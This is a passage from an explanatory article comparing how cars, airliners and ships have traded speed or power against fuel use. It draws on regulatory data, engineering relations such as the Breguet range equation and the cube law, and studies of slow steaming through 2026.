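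Another limitation is that the 60% figure describes cars that makers could have built but might not have been able to sell. Knittel says these calculations don't predict how a market would behave. Petrol was cheap in the 1990s, and a company that kept its cars as slow as they had been in 1980 would probably have lost customers. Engineers also might not have made the same discoveries if nobody had wanted more power.

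### How cleaner engines became stronger ones

Several technologies that carmakers adopted to meet emissions and fuel economy rules later helped them raise power. The most important was electronic fuel injection. The three-way catalytic converters that spread from about 1980 need a mixture with very close to just enough oxygen to burn all the fuel. A carburettor, which uses the flow of air to draw in fuel, cannot control the mixture very precisely. Carmakers therefore put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and used a computer to adjust the fuel many times a second.

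The same computer could deliver the best mixture for power when the driver pressed the accelerator down, and could time the spark more accurately. With a sensor to detect early ignition, it could also let the engine run closer to the point where that happens, which made higher compression ratios practical again on unleaded petrol. Ate Up With Motor dates the recovery in net power to the spread of electronic injection in the 1980s. Almost 80% of model year 2024 vehicles use a later form, direct injection, which sprays fuel straight into the cylinder.

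Extra valves and variable valve timing also helped. Four valves per cylinder let air in and exhaust out more freely than two, especially at high speed, and variable timing adjusts when the valves open to suit the driving conditions. According to engineering work that Knittel cites, multiple valves improve fuel efficiency by 2% to 5% and variable timing by about 2% to 3%. Both also raise power, and nearly all petrol engines now have them.

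A turbocharger uses the exhaust to spin a turbine that forces more air into the engine, so it can burn more fuel and make more power. Watten and colleagues, drawing on discussions with EPA engineers, list it as a technology that improves acceleration and leaves fuel economy unchanged. Knittel counts it as a way to save fuel. The difference depends on whether the maker also shrinks the engine. Adding a turbocharger to an existing engine makes the car faster, while adding one to a smaller engine can keep the power the same and save fuel. About 45% of vehicles from model year 2024 have one, and the average petrol engine has shrunk from nearly 300 cubic inches in 1975 to 159.

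These changes show up in specific power, the horsepower an engine makes per cubic inch of displacement. EPA finds that specific power has risen by about 0.02 hp per cubic inch every year for 50 years. It kept rising even in the late 1970s, when makers were fitting smaller engines and average horsepower was falling.

Although the trend is a straight line, growth has slowed in percentage terms. In 1975 an engine made a little under half a horsepower per cubic inch, so an extra 0.02 a year was a gain of about 4%. On a modern engine, the same increase is less than 2%.

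### Power and economy since 2004

After 2004, fuel economy and power began to rise together. By model year 2024, average fuel economy had increased by 41%, power by 23% and weight by 6%. The average new vehicle gets a record 27.2 mpg and reaches 60 mph in 7.5 seconds, less than half the time it took in the early 1980s.

Petrol prices rose in the 2000s and Congress tightened the standards in 2007, much as in the 1970s, but this time performance did not fall. Watten and colleagues attribute this partly to technology that had made fuel economy easier to improve. They estimate that a policy that raised fuel economy by 10% would have led makers to reduce size and acceleration by 15% in the late 1990s, but by only 8% by the 2010s. Buyers also wanted more size and acceleration, and this demand outweighed the effect of the rules.

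Battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which can run on either petrol or a charged battery, account for about a fifth of the gain in fuel economy since 2004. The EPA converts the electricity they use into equivalent miles per gallon, based on the energy in petrol. Without these vehicles, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 mpg instead of 27.2, and average power would have been 13 hp lower. At seven of the 14 largest manufacturers, average economy rose between 2019 and 2024 with these vehicles included and fell without them.

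Electric motors also weaken the trade-off between power and fuel economy. More powerful petrol cars and hybrids still tend to have lower fuel economy, but the EPA found no clear relationship among battery-electric cars. Tesla's 2024 cars averaged 420 hp and the equivalent of 117 mpg, compared with 191 hp and 28.7 mpg for Subaru's. This makes average horsepower across all cars harder to interpret, because a change in the mix of vehicles can shift it even if no individual model changes. The average fell by 10 hp in 2024, partly because battery-electric cars dropped from 10% of production to 7%.

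US regulators are now removing or relaxing the rules that favoured fuel economy. In February 2026 the EPA abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and in September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relaxed the fuel economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) justifies the change partly by arguing that the old standards had pushed manufacturers into design decisions that didn't match what buyers wanted. If that is true, and petrol stays affordable, the fuel economy of petrol cars should level off again while their power keeps rising. Preliminary figures for model year 2025, which predate the change, show both still rising, to 28.1 mpg and 264 hp.

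## Airliners: flat cruise speed and falling fuel burn

Carmakers went back to raising power once fuel became cheap, but airliners have never resumed the rise in speed that ended with the first jets. According to the IPCC report *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, propeller aircraft went from about 185 km/h to 555 km/h in 20 years, and the first commercial jets reached about 830 km/h at the end of the 1950s. Most jets since then have cruised at around 925 km/h.

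Engineers usually give a jet's speed as a Mach number, which is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. At 35,000 feet, a typical cruising height, Mach 0.85 is about 900 km/h. Apart from the supersonic Concorde, which served a small luxury market until 2003, airliners have stayed close to that figure:

| Aircraft | In service from | Cruise Mach number |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707-320B | 1962 | 0.83 |
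| Boeing 747-100 | 1970 | 0.86 |
| Boeing 777-200 | 1995 | 0.84 |
| Boeing 787-9 | 2014 | 0.85 |
| Airbus A350-900 | 2015 | 0.85 |
| Airbus A320neo | 2016 | 0.78 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | 2017 | 0.79 |

The 707's figure comes from Loftin's *Quest for Performance* (1985), the 747's from NASA, and the 777's from *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* (Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst, 2005). The rest come from PlaneFYI's *Cruise Speed*. The last two aircraft in the table are smaller and mostly fly shorter routes.

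Airliner cruise speed is better described as flat than falling, though some accounts say airliners have slowed down. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* compares 525 knots for the 707 with 480 to 510 knots today, but 525 knots is close to the 707's maximum cruising speed. Loftin puts its most economical speed at 550 miles per hour, or 478 knots, which is just below today's range.

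Over the same period, fuel burn per seat fell by more than half. Data in Peeters and colleagues' report imply that a 707-320 of 1959 burned about 51 grams of fuel per seat per kilometre and a 777-200 of 1995 about 21 grams, both with the densest seating on offer. A new generation of aircraft usually burns about 15% less fuel than the one it replaces (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025, *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*). On that basis, a 787 or A350 would burn roughly 18 grams.

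### Why airliners cruise near Mach 0.85

Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so some of it can reach the speed of sound while the aircraft is flying more slowly. The aircraft's speed when this first happens is its critical Mach number. Slightly above it, shock waves form on the wing and drag rises steeply.

Designers can raise the critical Mach number by sweeping the wings back, because the shock waves depend mainly on the part of the airflow that meets the wing's front edge at a right angle. For an idealised, infinitely long wing,

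critical Mach number (swept) = critical Mach number (straight) ÷ cos(sweep angle)

If a straight wing has a critical Mach number of 0.70, sweeping it back by 35°, the angle on the 707, raises the number to 0.85. Real wings gain less because air flows differently near the fuselage and wingtips.

Below the steep rise in drag, flying faster can actually save fuel. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight W, and thrust equals drag. Drag is W ÷ (L/D), where L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. If the engines burn c kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust, the aircraft uses c × W ÷ (L/D) of fuel in an hour, and in that hour it covers a distance V, its speed. Adding up the distance as the fuel burns off and the aircraft gets lighter gives the Breguet range equation:

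range = (V × L/D ÷ c) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

A designer gets the most distance from a given load of fuel by maximising V × L/D ÷ c. Suppose an aircraft has a lift-to-drag ratio of 19 at Mach 0.80, 18.5 at Mach 0.85 and 15 at Mach 0.90. If c stays constant, speeding up from Mach 0.80 to 0.85 increases the range by 3%, but going from 0.85 to 0.90 cuts it by 14%. In practice c rises with speed, so the best speed is a little lower.

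Airlines pay for time as well as fuel. As Edwards (2015) explains, a slower flight costs more in crew and maintenance, so the cheapest speed is somewhat above the one that uses the least fuel. Pilots set the balance by entering a cost index into the flight computer. Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, an article for Boeing's customers, defines it as

cost index = time cost ($ per hour) ÷ fuel cost (cents per pound)

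If time costs $2,000 an hour and fuel costs 40 cents a pound, the index is 50. If the fuel price doubles, the index drops to 25 and the computer selects a slower speed. At an index of zero, the computer minimises fuel burn regardless of flight time.

The same reasoning shows why fuel prices hardly change the speed of a jet. Let f(V) be the fuel burned per kilometre at speed V. The cost of a kilometre is then (time cost ÷ V) + (fuel price × f(V)), which is lowest when

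V² × f′(V) = time cost ÷ fuel price

The right-hand side is the cost index, apart from units. On the left, f′(V) is the extra fuel per kilometre for a little more speed, and it rises sharply where drag does. A large change in the index therefore moves the best speed only slightly. Ships don't face such a sharp rise in drag, and their speed follows the price of fuel much more closely.

In May 2026, when fuel was two to four times its price a year earlier, Aircraft IT's *When Every Fuel Drop Counts* advised airlines to set the cost index to zero. It estimated that a typical low-cost airline that had used an index of 10 would save about 1% of its fuel, while a short flight would take a few minutes longer. The estimate assumes that the airline also uses suitable software, which the article promotes, so the 1% figure is unlikely to be too low.

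### The Sonic Cruiser

In March 2001 Boeing proposed an airliner called the Sonic Cruiser, which would fly at up to Mach 0.98. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002), the aircraft was meant to shorten journeys by 15% to 20% at roughly the operating cost of Boeing's 767. The heads of several airlines were enthusiastic because they expected to charge business travellers more for the time saved.

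The terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the slump that followed changed their minds. American airlines lost more than $7 billion that year, and business travellers flew less and looked for cheaper tickets. Boeing then offered airlines a choice between the Sonic Cruiser and a design that used the same technology to cut operating costs by 15% to 20% at normal speeds. They chose the design with lower operating costs, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal.

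Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002. Norris reported in Flight International that the "vast majority of resources" would move to the efficient design, which became the 787. Boeing also planned to reuse its Sonic Cruiser research on materials and production methods.

This is unusually direct evidence of redirected effort, because Boeing was considering both options and its customers chose between them. It is weaker evidence that the faster aircraft would have worked, since Boeing never built one and an analyst told The Seattle Times that there were still doubts about the technology.

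Airliners can cruise faster than Mach 0.85. The Convair 990 of the early 1960s could cruise at Mach 0.89, although Convair built only 37. Loftin suggests that its limited range, smaller payload and late arrival put buyers off. In 1999 the IPCC predicted that average speeds would not rise significantly for 50 years, citing both physical and cost limits. The two are closely connected, since drag makes extra speed so expensive.

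### How fuel burn fell at constant speed

Most of the fall in fuel burn came from better engines. A jet engine produces thrust by pushing air backwards, and the thrust depends on the mass of air moved each second multiplied by the speed added to it. The energy left behind in the air depends on the same mass multiplied by the square of the added speed. An engine that moves twice as much air and adds half as much speed gives the same thrust but wastes half as much energy.

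The first 707s had turbojets, in which all the air passed through the hot core of the engine. In a turbofan, a large fan at the front sends some of the air around the core instead. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. Loftin gives a ratio of 1.43 for the turbofans on later 707s and 6.0 for the engines that airlines later fitted to some of the rival DC-8s. In the newest designs of 2009, according to the MIT School of Engineering, up to 93% of the air went around the core, a ratio of about 13.

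Mark Drela, the aeronautics professor MIT interviewed, explains that these engines are most efficient at lower speeds, so manufacturers prefer a somewhat slower aircraft. A slower aircraft needs less wing sweep, which makes it smaller, lighter and cheaper. The 777's wings sweep back 31.6°, compared with 35° on the 707. Progress in fuel economy made high speed relatively more expensive, which gave manufacturers another reason not to increase it.

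Designers had a similar choice with wings. In the early 1970s, NASA expected the next airliners to use the supercritical wing, whose shape delays the steep rise in drag. An aircraft with this wing could fly faster with little or no loss in lift-to-drag ratio, or fly at the same speed with a thicker, less swept wing, which weighs less for its length. The flat cruise speeds since then suggest manufacturers mostly used the improvement to save fuel. Winglets, small vertical surfaces at the wingtips, add a few percent to the lift-to-drag ratio.

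Estimates differ on how much each change contributed. Lee and colleagues, cited by Peeters and colleagues, credit engines with 69% of the improvement from 1960 to 2000 and aerodynamics with 27%, and find no contribution from lighter structures. The IPCC attributes about four-sevenths of the gain to engines and the rest to the airframe.

Lighter materials may matter more in recent designs. The 787 is mostly carbon-fibre composite, according to IEEE Spectrum's *60 Years Ago This Month*. But Zheng and Rutherford (2020), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, found that the average new aircraft's empty weight per unit of cabin floor stayed fairly stable from the mid-2000s to 2019. This is probably partly because most new airliners are single-aisle models with largely metal structures.

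Designers also accept higher fuel burn to meet other requirements. According to a design study that Peeters and colleagues cite, the Airbus A380 could have used up to 11% less fuel with a longer wing, but airports could handle a span of only 80 metres. Folding wingtips would have solved most of the problem. More recently, Airbus gave its A321XLR extra range by adding fuel capacity and strengthening the structure, and the added weight makes it less efficient than other new models.

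### The ICCT's record of fuel burn

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that advises environmental regulators, has the longest detailed record of new airliners' fuel burn. Its latest update, by Hameed and Rutherford, covers about 46,000 jets delivered between 1960 and 2024. They matched each type to a computer model of a similar aircraft and simulated flights with nine combinations of distance and load. They used standard seating densities so that airlines' cabin layouts would not affect the result. They also gave more weight to aircraft that sold well and burned more fuel.

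One of their two indicators is fuel per tonne-kilometre, which counts all the fuel used from gate to gate and divides it by the payload and distance. The other comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards:

metric value = (average fuel per km in cruise) ÷ (cabin floor measure)^0.24

ICAO compares this value with a limit that depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. It designed the metric to reward better technology rather than changes in what the aircraft can carry. For example, stretching a fuselage to fit more passengers lowers fuel per tonne-kilometre but has little effect on ICAO's metric. Small regional jets do badly on fuel per tonne-kilometre but well on ICAO's metric, whose limits are more lenient for light aircraft.

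Fuel per tonne-kilometre fell by 43% between 1970 and 2024, but the pace was very uneven:

| Period | Fuel per tonne-km (change per year) | ICAO metric (change per year) | New types entering service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −2.8% | −2.0% | 12 |
| 1970s | +0.4% | −0.2% | 17 |
| 1980s | −2.8% | −1.9% | 35 |
| 1990s | −0.8% | −1.0% | 53 |
| 2000s | −0.6% | −0.5% | 50 |
| 2010s | −2.0% | −1.0% | 40 |
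| 2020–2024 | +0.4% | −0.4% | 4 |

The figures for the 1960s are uncertain, because the computer models cover only about a third of that decade's passenger aircraft. Fuel burn rose in the 1970s largely because airlines bought more of the older, smaller types. The efficient new 747 made up almost 40% of deliveries in 1970, then settled at around 10%. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320 brought high-bypass engines to much of the market in the 1980s.

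Fuel per tonne-kilometre was then almost flat from 1990 to 2005. It began falling faster again with the 787, the A350 and new engines for the A320 and 737, although in 2005 the plateau could easily have been mistaken for the top of an S-curve. ICCT's *Overturning conventional wisdom on aircraft efficiency trends* links the slow years to cheap fuel between 1987 and 2004 and to ageing production lines. Zheng and Rutherford think a sharp rise in fuel prices around 2003 probably contributed to the recovery.

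The fuel burn of new airliners has been nearly flat again since 2020. ICCT's *Aircraft efficiency improvements have stalled, stronger standards needed* (2025) attributes this mainly to a lack of new designs. Certifications of new types fell from a peak of six a year in the late 1990s to less than one a year after 2020. Manufacturers have preferred to put new engines on old airframes, which costs less than designing a new aircraft but leaves out improvements in wings and structure. Apart from the 777X, Boeing plans no new type until the mid-2030s, and Airbus does not expect to replace the A320neo family until after 2035.

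On this account, fuel burn has gone flat because of product decisions, much as speed did. The ICCT supports this with an earlier estimate that manufacturers could cut the fuel burn of new aircraft by up to 2.2% a year until 2034 with technology that pays for itself. Regulation has put little pressure on them, since the average aircraft delivered in 2024 was already 8% better than the ICAO standard that will apply to all new aircraft from 2028.

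However, the number of new aircraft types is a poor guide to progress in fuel efficiency. Manufacturers introduced a record 32 types in the late 1990s, when fuel burned per tonne-kilometre fell by only 0.2% a year, and 17 between 2015 and 2019, when it fell by 3.5% a year. Across the ICCT's 13 five-year periods, the correlation between the number of new types and the rate of decline is close to zero. It matters more how much better the new types are and how many of them airlines buy.

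The ICCT's method is also more likely to show a stall when there are few new types. It assumes that an aircraft type burns the same amount of fuel throughout its production, so the average can change only when the mix of types changes. An engine upgrade that saves 2% or 3% on an existing model would not change the average. Since 2020, 99% of aircraft delivered have been types certified before that year.

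*The Emissions Case for Next-generation Aircraft* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, instead attributes a stall since 2024 to a historic backlog in deliveries of aircraft and engines. A backlog can slow the improvement of the whole fleet by keeping old aircraft in service longer, but it does not explain why the average *new* aircraft stopped improving four years earlier. The pandemic may explain part of that, since it shifted deliveries away from large twin-aisle aircraft.

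### Piston airliners and the choice of baseline

Most histories of airliner efficiency start with the first jets. Peeters and colleagues, at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, went back to the last large airliners with piston engines and propellers. They took the weight of fuel that each aircraft could carry with a full payload and compared it with how far the aircraft could fly on that fuel. Their data give these results in grams of fuel per seat-kilometre:

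| Aircraft | Year | Densest seating | Most spacious seating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1049 (piston) | 1952 | 23 | 27 |
| Douglas DC-7C (piston) | 1956 | 23 | 41 |
| Lockheed L-1649A (piston) | 1956 | 20 | 36 |
| Boeing 707-320 | 1959 | 51 | 68 |
| Boeing 707-120B | 1961 | 44 | 56 |
| Airbus A330-300 | 1995 | 20 | 29 |
| Boeing 777-200 | 1995 | 21 | 30 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 2002 | 23 | 26 |

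They concluded that the last piston airliners were about as fuel-efficient as the average jet of the mid-2000s and at least twice as efficient as the first jets. The result depends partly on seating. With the densest cabins, the piston aircraft match the modern jets, but with the most spacious ones, the two later piston models fall behind. But the method counts reserve fuel as burned, and piston airliners often carried enough for three extra hours, so their true consumption was lower than the table shows.

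Airlines accepted the higher fuel burn of the early jets because the jets were much faster. The Geography of Transport Systems lists the DC-7 at 555 km/h and the first 707 at 897 km/h, which is 62% faster. Jets also ran on kerosene, which was much cheaper than the petrol that piston engines needed. And jet engines were at the start of their development, whereas engineers had been refining piston engines for decades.

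The measured improvement in fuel efficiency therefore depends heavily on the starting point. The IPCC's figure of 70% starts with the de Havilland Comet 4, an early jet that burned unusually large amounts of fuel and sold in small numbers. Peeters and colleagues found an improvement of 55% when they started with the 707, and none when they started with the last piston airliners. Averages for the whole American fleet also depend heavily on the starting year. Energy use per seat-kilometre fell by 43% between 1960 and 2000, but by only 23% between 1955 and 2000, because the 1955 fleet still consisted mostly of piston aircraft.

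The environmental group that commissioned the study announced it under the title *Report Shows Fifty-Year Failure of Aviation Industry to Improve Fuel Efficiency*. The title is defensible for fuel alone, but it leaves out the gain in speed. A modern jet that matches a 1950s piston airliner in fuel per seat while flying about 60% faster has a much better trade-off between speed and fuel use. Either metric alone can hide this improvement if the start date is unlucky. Fuel burn looks flat from 1955 to 2000, and speed looks flat from 1960 onwards.

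The comparison with piston aircraft is also out of date. In the ICCT's series, the average new jet's fuel burn per tonne-kilometre has fallen by roughly another fifth since 2005, so a typical new airliner is now probably more fuel-efficient than the best piston models, as well as faster.

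## Ships: speed that follows the price of fuel

Slowing an airliner much below its usual speed saves little fuel. But a shipping company can nearly halve a ship's fuel use per mile by slowing it by a quarter, then speed it up again a few weeks later. In April 2026 the average container ship sailed at about 15 knots (28 km/h). The ocean liner *United States* averaged more than twice that speed across the Atlantic in 1952, and shipbuilders could still build a ship that fast. Some of today's ships are slow because their owners ordered slow designs, while others could go much faster if their operators were willing to pay for the fuel.

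### The cube law

Water resists a ship with a force that rises roughly with the square of the ship's speed, V. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the engine's power, and the fuel it burns in an hour, rises roughly with V³. A faster ship spends less time on each mile, so its fuel per mile rises with V³ ÷ V, or V². Compared with a ship at 24 knots, this gives:

| Speed (knots) | Fuel per hour | Fuel per mile | Time at sea |
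|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 | 67 | 77 | 114 |
| 18 | 42 | 56 | 133 |
| 15 | 24 | 39 | 160 |

A ship that slows from 24 to 18 knots therefore burns about 58% less fuel per hour and 44% less per mile, but takes a third longer to cover the same distance. Its owner needs about a third more ships to provide the same capacity at sea.

Time in port slightly reduces the number of extra ships needed. If each round trip on a weekly service takes six weeks at sea and two in port at 24 knots, the service needs eight ships. At 18 knots the time at sea rises to eight weeks, so it needs ten ships, or 25% more. The ten ships still burn 44% less fuel at sea than the eight did, because together they cover the same distance.

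*Optimal ship speed and the cubic law revisited*, by Adland, Cariou and Wolff, tests the cube law against daily reports from 16 crude oil tankers and finds that it holds only near the speed for which a ship was built. At lower speeds, slowing down saves less than the law predicts. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives the example of a loaded 63,000-tonne bulk carrier, which burns 180 kg of fuel per nautical mile at 15 knots and 155 kg at 12.5 knots. The saving is 14%, where the cube law predicts 31%. Slowing further to 10 knots saves only another 10 kg, and below about 9 knots fuel per mile starts to rise. One reason is that a ship also burns fuel to make electricity, and a slower voyage needs electricity for longer.

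### The cheapest speed

A slower voyage costs the owner time, just as a slower flight does for an airline. If an hour of the ship's time is worth H, fuel costs p per tonne and the ship burns kV² tonnes per mile, then

cost per mile = H ÷ V + p × k × V²

The cost is lowest when

V³ = H ÷ (2 × p × k)

If the price of fuel doubles, the best speed falls by 21%, for example from 24 knots to 19. H depends largely on freight rates, the prices customers pay to move cargo, because a ship that arrives early can start earning on its next voyage sooner. If freight rates double along with fuel, H roughly doubles too and the best speed stays about the same. Michael Beenstock and Andreas Vergottis found this pattern in data from 1962 to 1986. According to Lagouvardou, Psaraftis and Zis (2022), Beenstock and Vergottis's model showed that the ratio of freight rates to fuel prices strongly affects a ship's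 best speed.

### Ocean liners and the SL-7

For more than a century, passenger lines competed for the fastest crossing of the North Atlantic. The *Mauretania* averaged about 26 knots in 1909 and the *Queen Mary* almost 32 in 1938. In July 1952 the *United States* crossed eastbound in 3 days, 10 hours and 40 minutes, an average of 35.6 knots. By the cube law, going 12% faster than the *Queen Mary* would take about 40% more power in the same hull.

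Airlines began jet services across the Atlantic in 1958 and cut the crossing to less than half a day. Even a 40-knot liner would have taken about three days, so passengers in a hurry had little reason to pay for a faster ship. The *United States* left service in 1969. No liner has beaten its record of 35.6 knots, but catamaran ferries crossed faster in the 1990s on their way to new owners, so that speed was not the limit for a ship. The *Queen Mary 2*, which still sails the route, usually takes seven nights.

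Cargo lines tried high speed too. Sea-Land, the company with which Malcom McLean had pioneered container shipping, ordered eight fast ships in 1969 and received them in 1972 and 1973. These SL-7s ran at 33 knots when 26 was typical, according to *America's remarkable record-breaking ships*, a history from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST. Each ship's steam turbines produced 120,000 horsepower, half as much as those of the *United States*. The cube law implies that a ship needs twice as much power at 33 knots as at 26 and burns about 60% more fuel per mile.

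Oil cost about $3 a barrel when Sea-Land ordered the ships, nearly $12 by early 1974, and more than $30 after the Iranian revolution of 1979. The SL-7s worked as intended, but their fuel bills made them uneconomic. In 1981 the US Navy bought six of them for $207.5 million (MarineLink, *Navy Buys Six SL-7 Sea-Land Containerships In $207.5-Million Contract*, 1981), and by 1982 it had all eight. The Navy valued speed more than Sea-Land's customers did because it wanted to move military equipment quickly in an emergency, and it cared less about the price of fuel.

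### Slow steaming

Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low through the 1990s. Container lines went back to ordering fast ships, and by the early 2000s large new ones were typically designed for about 25 knots. Starting in 2006, the Danish shipping company Maersk took delivery of an even faster class, built to cruise at 29 knots between China and the United States.

Marine fuel rose to about $700 a tonne by July 2008, and operators began slow steaming, which means sailing well below the speed a ship can sustain. Maersk adopted it widely in 2009 and 2010, at around 18 knots. By 2010 nearly all the global container lines were doing it, and some ships returning from Europe to Asia, often with many empty containers, sailed at 14 to 16 knots. Maersk laid up five of its 29-knot ships in a Scottish sea loch.

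Expensive fuel explains why slow steaming began, but only partly why it spread. The price of fuel fell by more than half in the second half of 2008, when the financial crisis cut trade. Shipping lines were also receiving new ships ordered during the boom. Freight rates fell, so an hour of a ship's time was worth less, and slowing the fleet put surplus ships to use. Slow steaming requires extra ships, which would have cost much more if lines had been short of them.

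### How strongly speed responds

Fuel prices and freight rates often rise together because a global boom raises demand for both oil and shipping. This makes it hard for researchers to measure how either one affects ship speed. Shipowners want to slow down when fuel prices rise and speed up when freight rates rise, so a simple comparison of speeds and fuel prices may show no relationship even if both effects are strong.

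Ollila, Merkel and Börjesson (2025), in *Effect of fuel prices on sailing speeds in short-sea shipping*, deal with this by using only fuel price changes caused by oil supply disruptions. They studied general cargo ships in the Baltic Sea and along the Norwegian coast from 2007 to 2018. Their preferred estimate of the elasticity of speed is −0.08, so a 10% rise in the fuel price slows ships by about 0.8%. At that rate, doubling the price would slow them by about 5%, a quarter of the 21% in the simple theory.

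Felbermayr and Stamer, in *Time is Oil*, also find that ships slow down when fuel becomes more expensive. They matched position data for the world's container ships from 2014 to 2020 with the ships' characteristics, and compared how different ships reacted to fuel price changes. By their calculation, the extra time at sea added more to the cost of trade than the accompanying rise in freight rates did.

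Other studies find little or no effect. Adland and Jia (2018), in *Dynamic speed choice in bulk shipping*, calculated average speeds for nearly 18,000 voyages by bulk carriers, which transport loose cargo such as grain and iron ore. Owners did not appear to adjust speed to fuel prices or freight rates. A ship's age, design speed and load explained some of the variation in speed, but most remained unexplained. The voyages took place in 2011 and 2012, when fuel was expensive but its price was fairly steady, so the price may have varied too little to reveal a response.

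Schroten, Nelissen and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period in *Impact of fuel prices on energy efficiency of maritime ships*, using monthly average speeds for 15 classes of ship from 2012 to 2024. They found that speeds rose slightly when fuel prices did, contrary to the theory. Their model fitted the data very poorly, and they suspect it lacked important variables such as weather and contract terms. Ollila and colleagues think that studies produce biased estimates when they ignore the link between fuel prices and freight rates, which could explain some of the disagreement.

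Contracts are a plausible reason for ship speeds to respond weakly to fuel prices. Often one company owns a ship and another hires it, and the contract may fix the speed or make one company pay for fuel when the other's decisions determine how much the ship burns. Container lines also publish schedules, which they can't change every time the price of fuel moves. A ship already near its most economical speed, like SINTEF's bulk carrier at 10 knots, has little to gain from slowing further.

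Ships may also respond unevenly to fuel prices. In a 2018 study by Acik and Baser, described by Schroten and colleagues, bulk carriers slowed down when fuel prices rose but did not speed up when prices fell. However, record freight rates pushed the average speed of bulk carriers to its highest level in a decade in September 2021, according to S&P Global (2021).

### Speeds in 2026 and the Red Sea diversions

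Operators reacted quickly to a recent jump in fuel prices. War in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz from 28 February 2026, and S&P Global's index of common marine fuel prices rose from $528 a tonne on 27 February to $1,022 on 19 March. The average speed of the world's container ships fell from 15.58 knots in the last quarter of 2025 to 15.22 by mid-April, with most of the drop coming after the war began, according to figures from the research firm Alphaliner in ENGINE's *Costly bunker fuel puts brakes on boxship speeds* (2026). On 14 April it was 15.18 knots, the lowest since March 2023.

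The change was fast but small. A 2.3% fall in speed after a near doubling in the price of fuel implies an elasticity of about −0.03, weaker than Ollila and colleagues' estimate. Six weeks may have been too short for lines to rewrite their schedules. Rising freight rates also gave them a reason not to slow down. 冯 (2026), in *2026年全球海上贸易可能零增长？*, reports UN figures showing that container spot rates more than doubled between January and August. In March 2023, when ships were last this slow, fuel was much cheaper but freight rates had slumped.

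Speeds fell by 3.6% on routes from the Far East to South America and Oceania but rose by 1.3% between the Far East and Europe. Alphaliner links the increase to ships avoiding the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in late 2023. Most container lines then started to sail around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal.

The detour adds roughly a third to a voyage from China to northern Europe. To arrive in the same number of days, a ship would have to sail a third faster. By the cube law it would burn 78% more fuel per mile, and about 2.4 times as much over the whole voyage. Shipping lines therefore made up for most of the extra distance by using more ships, and raised speeds only slightly. Across all shipping, the average voyage lengthened from 4,831 miles in 2018 to 5,245 in 2024, according to UN figures reported by trans.info.

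Container lines are returning to the Red Sea. From mid-September to mid-October 2026, services using that route accounted for 63% of capacity between the Far East and Europe (Ship & Bunker, *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*). Shorter voyages free up ships, and an analyst at the freight data firm Xeneta expects this to put downward pressure on freight rates in 2027 (Ship & Bunker, *Red Sea Container Shipping Return Gains Pace as Capacity Doubles*, 2026). If rates fall, the simple theory predicts that ships will slow down even if fuel gets no more expensive.

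### Operating speed and design speed

A ship's operating speed is how fast its crew sails it, and its design speed is the speed for which naval architects shaped the hull and chose the engine. An operator can change the operating speed within days, but changing the design speed usually requires a major refit or a new ship.

Slow steaming first changed how fast ships were run and then how they were designed. In 2013 Maersk introduced the Triple-E class, which can reach 23 knots but is designed to cruise at 16. The first ships each carry about 18,000 standard containers with engines of 80,000 horsepower, while an SL-7 carried about 2,200 containers with 120,000 horsepower. Larger ships need less power per container, which explains much of the difference, but a large part comes from the Triple-E's lower speed.

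By the cube law, a ship built for 20 knots instead of 25 needs an engine only about half as powerful, which is cheaper and lighter. In tracking data, this ship looks the same as a 25-knot ship sailing at 20. But if freight rates later make 25 knots worthwhile, the 25-knot ship can speed up, while the 20-knot ship would need an engine almost twice as powerful.

Schroten and colleagues found that ship design responds much more clearly to fuel prices than sailing speed does. Using data on about 28,000 ships, they estimated that a 1% rise in fuel prices improves the design efficiency of new ships by 0.26% six years later. The effect was strongest for container ships, weaker for tankers and close to zero for bulk carriers. The delay is plausible because owners wait to see whether a price rise will last, and shipyards then need years to design and build the ships.

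Only part of this efficiency gain comes from new knowledge. The study's measure is roughly engine power divided by cargo capacity and design speed, and lower is better. It falls with the square of design speed when a designer chooses a lower speed and a smaller engine to match. Going from 25 knots to 20 would therefore improve it by 36% by moving along the trade-off frontier, with no advance in technology. Clarksons Research estimates, in Ship & Bunker's *IBIA 2026* (2026), that new ships are about 50% more fuel-efficient than those built 15 years ago. Some of that gain comes from better hulls, propellers and engines, but some comes from larger ships and, at least among container ships, lower design speeds.

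International rules now discourage a return to high speeds. Since 2013 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has set minimum design efficiency standards for new ships, which now require most of them to improve by 30% on a baseline from the 2000s. Since 2023 the Energy Efficiency Existing Ship Index (EEXI) has applied a similar design standard to ships already in service, and the Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) has graded each large ship from A to E every year on the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of cargo capacity and distance.

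Owners can meet the EEXI standard by limiting engine power, an option that the shipping software company Veson Nautical (2024) describes for conventional engines. Because of the cube law, a 30% cut in power would lower top speed by only 11%, from 25 knots to about 22. This would not slow a ship already sailing at 16 knots, but it would limit how much the ship could speed up in a boom. The CII affects speed more directly, since slowing down is one of the easiest ways to get a better grade. However, its enforcement is weak. A ship rated E, or D for three years in a row, needs an improvement plan, but the IMO rules impose no fine.

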